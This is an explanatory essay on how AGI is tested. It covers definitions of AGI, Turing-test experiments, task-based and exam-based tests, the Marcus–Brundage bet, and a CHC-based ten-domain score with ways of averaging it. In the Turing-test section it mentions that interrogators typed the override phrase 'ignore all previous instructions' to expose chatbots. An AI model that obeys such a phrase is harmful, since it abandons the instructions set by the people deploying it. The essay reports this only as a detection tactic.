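# Do tests for artificial general intelligence measure only a narrow part of human ability?

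## What it means to test a machine for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the wide range of mental work people do, rather than a single job such as playing chess or filtering spam. Researchers disagree on its exact definition and on whether it exists yet. They have proposed many tests for it, such as conversations, school exams and unfamiliar puzzles, and nearly all of them are based on things people do.

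In September 2026 two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI trained the model on, wrote on X that AGI had arrived (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

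Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test, as the AGI Society pointed out within days in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), before comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. Brockman was fairly open about this. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI is now a marketing term. Huang had used a specific measure in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that by this measure AGI already existed, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* His September post did not mention the billion-dollar company, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang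 has declared*.

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The analyst firm Forrester reports the reply in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It thinks Marcus has a similar problem, because he helped write one definition of AGI and then turned to a list of ten feats, some of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. It is hard to tell who is right without first knowing what a test result can establish.

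### The parts of a test

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. A hypothetical planning benchmark might have 100 questions, each of which gives a railway timetable and a journey and asks for the connections that arrive earliest. A correct route earns one point, and any other answer earns none. This benchmark also becomes an *AGI test*, with no change to its questions, if somebody puts it forward as evidence for or against AGI.

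Suppose a system answers 82 questions correctly on a test that uses timetables to measure planning. Its *score* is 82, and planning is the *construct*, the ability the test is meant to measure. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures its construct. The score may overstate the system's ability to plan if its training data included the timetables and answers, because it may have memorised the routes and be unable to plan a new one. If the timetables are blurred scans, the score may understate the ability of a system that plans well but reads badly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), identifies both problems, contaminated data and tasks that fail to isolate the ability, and recommends keeping test questions private.

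Chance also affects scores. If the 100 questions are a random sample of all such questions, a score of 82 has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100), or about 4 points, so a system that scores 79 is not clearly worse. AI systems that generate text can also answer the same question differently on a second attempt, and Burnell and colleagues warn that this can make results vary wildly on long tasks.

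Whether 82 is a good score depends on the *human baseline*, the human result that the testers compare it with. If commuters stopped at a station average 60 and ticket clerks average 95, a system that scores 82 is above human level by the first baseline and below it by the second. Burnell and colleagues want the baseline to come from a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, in the newsletter One Useful Thing, says that a later model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. That is a much higher standard than a secondary education, but it covers a narrower range of tasks, since it leaves out physical work and dealing with other people.

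The last piece is the *harness*, the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. It supplies the timetable as a picture or as rows of text, and it keeps the model's notes from one question to the next or discards them. If the harness also lets the model call a route-finding program, the score may well rise to 100, but the program will be doing most of the planning. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning between moves, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, tools included, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and because people will use the whole. They concede the awkward consequence that giving a system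 a tool can make it count as more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, but hardly anyone noticed. In 2001 a group of researchers around Ben Goertzel were looking for a title for a book about machines that could handle many kinds of problem, at a time when most of the field built programs for one. According to Kahn, Goertzel considered calling this "real AI" or "strong AI". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested "artificial general intelligence" and its abbreviation without knowing of Gubrud's paper. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the group learned of the earlier use only around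 2005, when a stranger said in an online discussion that the term was his.

The two early definitions, both reproduced by Burnell and colleagues, each combine several requirements. Gubrud wrote of systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. They had to acquire general knowledge as well as reason with it, which requires learning. They also had to be usable in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, which requires breadth and, more or less, the power to replace people. In their 2007 book, Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin asked for autonomy, in the form of some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control"; breadth, meaning the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts; and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built. Their definition does not compare the system with human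 beings.

Later definitions returned to the comparison with humans. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, now describes AGI as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", and Kahn asks which things and which people. OpenAI's 2018 charter added an economic criterion, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kahn also cites a report by The Information that a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, a condition that a very narrow but lucrative product could meet. Legg, who gave AGI its name, does not seem to think it has arrived. In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

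### Four senses of generality

A system's generality is separate from how well it performs. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them for almost anything. He concludes that AGI arrived years ago. Anyone who disagrees probably also requires a certain level of performance, or means something else by "general", which has at least four possible meanings.

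Most of the definitions above use the *human-breadth sense*, in which a system is general if it matches the range of abilities of an ordinary educated adult. Suitable training on enormous records of everything such adults already do might produce a system that could chat, fill in a tax form, follow a film and give directions. But if the system never changed after training, it would keep losing at a newly invented card game however often it played, and it would fail in any setting unlike those in the records. If it also cost more to run than a salary, nobody would use it for much. Such a system would have none of the other kinds of generality, and it would have human breadth only if the list of adult abilities were limited to skills that adults already have. Adults can also learn new card games, and the system would fail by Burnell and colleagues' list of ten mental faculties because that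 list includes learning.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, holds that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of what it already knows. In this *learning sense*, a general system acquires unfamiliar skills from little experience. Such a system could still lack breadth. For example, a program might master any small grid game within ten minutes, faster than a person would, and forget it on starting the next. It might know no language or facts about the world, be unable to learn anything that isn't presented as a grid, and be of no use to a business or laboratory. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, leans toward Chollet's view when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first.

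In the *universal sense*, generality means doing well across all possible environments, not only human ones. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test in this spirit. According to the AGI Society, it generates interactive environments by a procedure and is meant to suit agents of any level and speed. For example, a system would be general in this sense if it could find a good strategy in almost any world that gives it signals and rewards, even if that took millions of attempts. It could be hopeless in offices and at dinner parties and still have an excellent average, because these are a tiny share of all possible worlds. It would not be general in the learning sense, because it needs so many attempts, and it would not transform anything if it took longer than anyone could wait.

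Finally, a system is general in the *impact sense* if it has the capabilities that would let AI transform research, the economy or the balance of power. A program that only designed better AI chips and training methods could qualify if it did this well enough to multiply the speed of AI research, even if it could not hold a conversation, learn a second trade or do anything useful outside its field. It is a bit odd to call such a program "general", but people use the word this way when they are mainly concerned with AI's consequences.

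Huxiu blames the September quarrel on four incompatible definitions of AGI. OpenAI defines it by economic value, Chollet by learning efficiency, DeepMind by a profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic by the acceleration of research. DeepMind's definition fits the human-breadth sense and Chollet's the learning sense, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's are two versions of the impact sense. None of the four uses the universal sense. Goertzel's book and OpenAI's charter both also call for autonomy, which is independent of all these senses, since any of the imagined systems could work alone or wait for a person's approval at every step.

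### Three claims inside one question

The complaint that AGI tests are narrow can mean any of these:

1. The tests sample few human abilities.
2. Human abilities are themselves a small part of the abilities that are possible.
3. Passing the tests is weak evidence about advanced AI, that is, about AI capable enough to have effects of the kind the impact sense names.

People often confuse these claims, but each can be true while the others are false. A benchmark made up only of programming problems tests very little of what a person can do, yet a high score on it could still be strong evidence about advanced AI if programming is what limits AI research. A system could pass tests of every ability an educated adult has and still be the expensive one described above, which changes nothing. And even a test that covered all human abilities might cover only a small part of what minds can do.

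To find out whether the tests sample only a few human abilities, we need a list of abilities, or of kinds of work. A test's *coverage* is the share of the list that it touches at all, so it depends on who drew up the list. The timetable benchmark touches planning, reasoning and some reading, but not conversation, music or judging other people's moods. It also matters whether success on the sampled abilities goes along with success on the others. In people it tends to, which is why a psychologist can learn a lot from a short battery of tests. We can find out whether the same is true of machines only by comparing the scores of many systems on many tests. If AI systems have *jagged profiles*, with very high scores on some abilities and very low ones on others compared with people, a small sample is a much poorer guide.

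Judging how much of the range of possible abilities humans have requires evidence about people, not AI systems' scores. That evidence must be either tasks that animals or machines can do and humans cannot, or mathematical arguments about how a human-like learner would perform across all possible tasks. The answer depends heavily on how one counts tasks, since any actual creature will look narrow against a set that includes every conceivable environment. Goertzel tells Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Burnell and colleagues do measure machines against people, but they acknowledge that some of human cognition may be irrelevant to artificial systems and that those systems will probably turn out to have processes humans lack.

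The claim about advanced AI is best checked outside the test, by seeing whether the systems that scored higher went on to do more in laboratories and firms, and whether any system had large effects despite a poor score. In Roytburg's article, Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, proposes also looking at real interest rates (rates after inflation). Faster growth should raise them by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth, so if investors expected AI to transform the economy, real rates would be near 10%. They are far below that, and Astra's release hardly moved them. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT whose paper Halperin cites, found that long-term US Treasury yields have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests that the markets were disappointed. The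 evidence is indirect, because bond prices depend on investors' expectations, which can be wrong, and because AI could upset the balance of power between states without raising growth at all.

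## Tests by conversation, everyday task and examination

### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known AGI test in 1950, long before anyone used the term. In his imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing let the interrogator choose the topics, which could come from "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", so a round tests only the abilities the interrogator thinks to ask about.

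Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run versions of the Turing test on language models since 2023. They first put OpenAI's GPT-4 into a public online game, where with its best instructions it passed 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen 2023). In a controlled experiment a year later, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for humans only 67% of the time (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen 2024). Each judge in that experiment talked to a single witness, which probably helped GPT-4, because judges could compare it only with their memory of how people write and nothing prevented them from calling every witness human.

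Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to Turing's format with two witnesses. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator, on a split screen resembling a messaging app. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which witness they thought was human, and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

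They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and for comparison GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA helped show whether the interrogators were just guessing, in which case they would choose any machine about half the time. The interrogators chose ELIZA over the real person in 23% of games, GPT-4o in 21% and Llama in 56%. They chose GPT-4.5 in 185 of 254 games, or 73%, well above the 50% needed to pass.

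Llama and GPT-4.5 did this well only when they had a character to play. Their instructions described a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, is a bit nerdy and introverted, mostly answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know much about the world. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to convince the interrogator but no character, its win rate fell from 73% to 36%. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both conditions, so they cannot explain the drop.

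Jones and Bergen do not think this matters much. They point out that a developer could train the model to behave this way permanently, and that being able to change its manner easily is part of a model's flexibility. They also argue that superficial tricks can make a machine lose but cannot make it win, because it has to seem more human than an actual person in the same round. That last argument seems a little too strong. If an interrogator decides mainly on style, a machine with a convincing style can beat a person who writes stiffly.

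Many interrogators judged witnesses by their style. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons for a verdict concerned how a witness wrote, such as a typo. Verdicts that cited something the witness did not know were among the most accurate, which means that a modern language model can pass only if its replies leave out much of its knowledge. The most successful interrogators said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried either.

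A machine can therefore pass the game, as people actually play it, without showing any mathematical ability, memory of the day before or plan that lasts longer than five minutes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that people underestimate Turing's test because they forget that the judge may ask off-the-wall questions. His argument is a fair defence of the test Turing described, but not much of a defence of the results so far. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer games, expert interrogators and a reward for correct verdicts, which would all make the test harder. It isn't clear how much expertise would help. In 2023 they found that people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them, but in 2025 they found no consistent effect.

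Chen and colleagues argued in 2026 that passing the Turing test is evidence of AGI. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on a benchmark does not by itself entail general intelligence. Jones and Bergen are closer to Marcus, since they describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness and only indirectly of intelligence. Their result does show that a machine can replace a stranger in a short text chat without the other person noticing, which is reason enough to worry about fraud.

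### Coffee, a degree and a job

Other researchers replaced conversation with tasks that a general machine should be able to do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes this list alongside the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine passes the coffee test if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

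The coffee test requires some generality because the kitchen belongs to a stranger. Nobody can program the robot in advance with the position of the mugs or the workings of the coffee maker, so it has to recognise objects, search cupboards and keep looking if the first one holds only plates. But it need not speak, count beyond small numbers or understand why people drink coffee. A company could train a robot on many thousands of kitchens until it passed, and the robot might still be bad at making a bed. The test can also underrate intelligence, since a brilliant system with no body would fail it, as would a brilliant person who could not move. GPT-6 Astra is software, so it could take the test only if someone connected it to a robot, and the result would depend heavily on the robot.

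In Ben Goertzel's robot student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes in the same way as the human students and earns a degree. This tests much more than making coffee does, because the robot has to keep learning for several years, write essays, follow seminars and presumably do some group work. A chatbot that writes a passing answer to an exam question has done only the exam part. Still, the meaning of "general" here depends on what a university chooses to teach, and a student can graduate in economics without being able to cook, comfort a child or mend a tap.

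Nils Nilsson, a Stanford AI researcher, proposed an employment test in 2005. It would measure machines' progress toward human level by the share of ordinary paid jobs they could do acceptably. Nilsson drew on the labour market instead of choosing the abilities himself, and the result is a percentage instead of a pass or a fail. The test leaves out everything people do without pay, including bringing up their own children. Nobody can run the whole test on one system, though later benchmarks have applied the idea to samples of paid work.

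### Ten tasks and a bet

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age in September 2026 that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". One way round this is to combine several tests. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a list of ten tasks on 30 December 2024 as the terms of a bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, pays $20,000 to charity if AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus pays $2,000 if it can do eight or more. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence of generality. Shortened a little, the tasks are:

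1. Follow a new mainstream film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
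7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need an expert and four push the limits of the most proficient people. The pass mark of eight is a problem if AGI means matching an ordinary educated adult. Someone who could do all four ordinary tasks and both expert ones would still need two of the remaining four, which hardly anyone alive could manage. The list is also lopsided, because a system that scored eight would have shown great ability in writing, programming or science, but not that it could work in a team, calm an angry customer or use its hands. Marcus's earlier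 lists included physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The two men dropped these partly so that the bet would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

The rules for judging are more carefully written than the list of tasks. The tasks may not be split among ten completely separate systems, although some tailoring is acceptable, since people also prepare before they write a first screenplay. A panel decides whether each task is feasible with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage suggest setting at a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count as feasible even if no company has attempted it. For the tenth task, they later suggested using 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which must be translated correctly.

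*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him an 83% chance of winning. A Physics Forums thread by gleem, *On Progress Toward AGI*, reproduces Marcus's first reaction to Astra in September 2026. He called the model impressive but wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. According to an unsigned web summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, he credited Astra with one or two, but his own post is better evidence of what he thinks.

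### Two questions for forecasters

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, also has two questions about when AGI will arrive, and each needs a definition precise enough to judge whether it has. The less demanding definition, for "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition. The system must also score at least 90% on sentences that test whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to, and reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Finally, it must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

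For the harder question, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with interrogators who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must control a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from the instructions. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems like those in job interviews.

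These definitions reduce "general" to four items each, chosen to be unlike one another. This is a reasonable way to make a short list stand for a long one, since a narrow system is unlikely to pass four unrelated tests by luck. But a system could pass all four and still be very bad at something the list leaves out, such as managing a budget. And because the system must pass every item, a single item that developers neglect can keep the definition from being met. For example, an AI company has little commercial reason to make its best model explore an Atari game from 1984.

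The eight-out-of-ten rule is more lenient than requiring four out of four. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of passing each item and the items are independent. It would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing all four items, but a 68% chance of passing at least eight out of ten. Real items are not independent, so the exact figures mean little, but the number of items a system may fail can matter as much as which items are on the list.

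### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025 the best models scored around 90% on MMLU, which left little room to tell them apart. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a much harder exam of the same name. The exam has 2,500 questions by specialists in fields from topology and organic chemistry to linguistics and political science, according to *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on AI agents that uses it. The questions are multiple choice or short answer, and many include a diagram, an equation or a table. Every question has a definite answer that a grader can check, so a system can do well without choosing a research problem, staying with a project for a month or persuading a colleague.

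Before accepting a question, the organisers gave it to several leading models, and they kept it only if the models failed. This makes sense for an exam that is supposed to leave room for improvement, but the selection itself lowers the early scores. Suppose a model correctly answers 700 of 1,000 draft questions. If the organisers discard those 700 and publish the other 300, the model will score close to zero on the published exam, even though it could answer 70% of the questions the specialists originally wrote.

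The same selection exaggerates later progress. Suppose a new model can answer the same 700 drafts and 60 more. The score rises from 70% to 76% on the full set of drafts, but from 0% to 20% on the published exam. Faulty questions are also more likely than sound ones to pass the filter. If a specialist writes down the wrong answer, a model that works out the right one appears to fail, and the question stays in unless a human reviewer notices the error.

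In practice the early scores were slightly above zero, partly because models answer differently on a second attempt and can guess on multiple choice. When the exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o answered about 3% of the questions correctly and no leading model reached 10%. In September 2026 the AGI Society listed GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. Astra had tools and the January 2025 models did not, so some of the gain may come from the tools. A web search could even find a question posted online with its answer.

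Neither figure is much evidence for or against generality in the sense of human breadth. An ordinary educated adult would score close to zero, and so would most professors outside their own fields. Astra's 57.2% is probably higher than any one person could score, since few people know both topology and organic chemistry. A system could fail this exam even if it matched an ordinary adult in everything, and one that did very well on it might still be unable to follow a film.

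A more basic objection from critics of exams as AGI tests is that exams work for people because those who know the answers usually have other abilities that the exam doesn't test. A medical student who passes the final papers has generally also spent years on wards, and can take a history, notice that a patient is frightened and remember what happened last week. Examiners test the part that is easy to mark and infer the rest. A model may have learned the answers from text and have none of the other abilities, so the same mark would support a much weaker conclusion about it. Psychologists would say that nobody has shown measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in people and models.

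Defenders of closed questions can accept all this and still reply that the questions measure real knowledge. A right answer to a problem the model has not seen before counts however the model found it, and a vague but confident paragraph earns nothing on a short-answer question. Such knowledge is useful to a chemist whether or not the model could run the laboratory. The reply seems correct to me about knowledge, but it gives no reason to infer professional competence from the score, and somebody has to watch the system do the job to judge that.

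### Which tests anyone has run on Astra

The AGI Society published its comparison of Astra with the proposed tests on 10 September 2026. "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI," it wrote. Its table lists what each proposal evaluates and Astra's result. The entry for Turing's imitation game is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning evidence from OpenAI's earlier models. The entry is the same for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain by its design. The society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other dimensions that researchers have proposed.

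OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. All three test work at a keyboard, which is where OpenAI's customers will use the model and where tests are cheap to mark. The coffee test needs a robot and the robot student test takes years, so their absence isn't surprising. Cost is a weak reason for leaving out the imitation game, since Jones and Bergen paid their 158 Prolific participants $13.75 each, or roughly $2,200 in total.

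The society also warns against crediting one system with the work of another. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. If the proof holds up, the internal model would deserve credit for the discovery. Astra's part would resemble the tenth task on the Marcus–Brundage list, although that task requires 20 papers from the existing literature.

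## How much of the human mind the tests cover

The coffee test, the robot student test and the Marcus–Brundage bet use tasks that their creators thought would need a general mind. None of the creators started from a list of human abilities, so it is hard to say what share of those abilities their tasks cover. Psychologists have been drawing up such lists for about a century, and two groups of AI researchers have recently used that work to design AGI tests.

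### How psychologists list abilities

The main tool is *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding what many tests have in common. Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people a dozen tests and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. People with large vocabularies usually do well on general knowledge, and people who can picture a shape rotated can usually picture a flat sheet folded into a box. The correlation between vocabulary and folding is weaker.

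Factor analysis explains this pattern with a few hidden quantities called *factors*. In the simplest version, a person's score on a test equals their level on the factor times the test's *loading* (how strongly the test depends on the factor), plus a remainder specific to that test. If two tests share one factor and have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Psychologists look for a small set of factors that reproduces all the correlations reasonably well, then name each factor after what its tests seem to share.

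The best-known result is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of *narrow abilities*, such as repeating a string of digits or finding a route through a maze. The middle layer groups narrow abilities that correlate with each other into *broad abilities*, such as working memory or visual processing. The broad abilities also correlate with each other, at least in people, so the theory puts a single general factor at the top.

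CHC theory's list of abilities comes from factor analysis, which can find an ability only if somebody has written tests for it and people's scores on those tests differ. If every adult in the sample can tell a cup from its shadow, everybody gets full marks, the scores correlate with nothing and no factor appears, however hard the task is for a machine. CHC theory is therefore a good guide to how people differ, but it may miss things that nearly everyone can do.

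### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory to build a test for AGI, which it defines as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has done much to develop CHC theory. They divided the mind into ten domains, each worth 10% of the score, so 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

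| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out the chance that a flight is overbooked | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
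| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a limerick after 48 hours of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two drum rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
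| Speed | Close all the tabs in a browser, one by one | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which are roughly what schools teach. It earned 28 of the other 70. It could transcribe speech as well as a person, but it earned no points for rhythm or musical judgement. It could reason deductively and plan a trip, but it failed a card-sorting test in which the player has to work out an unstated rule from feedback and abandon it when the rule changes. It also made things up too often to earn any of the four points for avoiding that.

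Neither model earned a point on any of the tests of long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues count a chatbot's ability to repeat something from earlier in a conversation as working memory. To test storage, the examiner gives the system some material, ends the session, and asks about the material in a new one after two days' or a week's worth of other experiences, with outside tools switched off. The material might be a 3,000-word story, a set of faces with names, an invented cipher or a request to use the Oxford comma from now on.

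Developers can work around the problem by pasting long records into the model's *context*, the text available to it when it answers, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and do not scale to work that builds up over weeks. Burnell and colleagues, who wrote the Google DeepMind framework, would test how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, and would let it use its built-in tools. A product that saved good notes about its user could do fairly well by their standard without being able to learn anything in the sense Hendrycks and colleagues mean.

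The scores are less exact than they look because the test consists of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two people can give the same system different scores.

Many of the points are also all or nothing. To get the two points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests whether it can read a clock face. GPT-5 scored zero, which could mean that it could barely reason about pictures, or only that it fell short on one of the five. The rules for knowledge are less strict. A system earns both points for science if it gets top marks in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, on exams that American high school students take for university credit.

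A well-educated adult might not score near 100. Full marks require competition-level algebra, calculus with several variables and a score in the top tenth of the population on Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which a university degree does not guarantee. They report no scores for actual people, so there is no human baseline to compare with the 57.

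The profile is also getting old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. GPT-5's zeros may not apply to GPT-6 Astra.

### Ten scores in one number

Adding up the ten scores amounts to taking their *arithmetic mean* as percentages of full marks. GPT-5's percentages are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took this to suggest that AI was "already halfway to AGI" and that the rest would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, who also helped create the score, gave a 50% chance that some system would reach 95 by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He later added, in a note to a repost of the essay, that newer models had made him more confident.

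Describing the score as "halfway" assumes that each point is about as hard to gain as the last. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the total rose by 30 points, but the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not rise. These three domains contain 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacked. Khoja may be right that these points will come soon, but the earlier gains are little evidence for this because they came from other domains.

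The arithmetic mean also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have a form of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

The *geometric mean* takes the engine analogy more seriously. To find it, one multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's scores include a zero, so the product is zero, and so is the root:

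(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

GPT-5's ten scores therefore put it 57% of the way to AGI by their arithmetic mean and 0% by their geometric mean. Neither figure seems quite right. If its memory storage score rose from 0 to 1%, the arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, but the geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 39%. Such a small improvement in memory surely isn't worth that much.

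Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. It uses a family of averages that differ in how far they let strengths make up for weaknesses:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. By this averaged score, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

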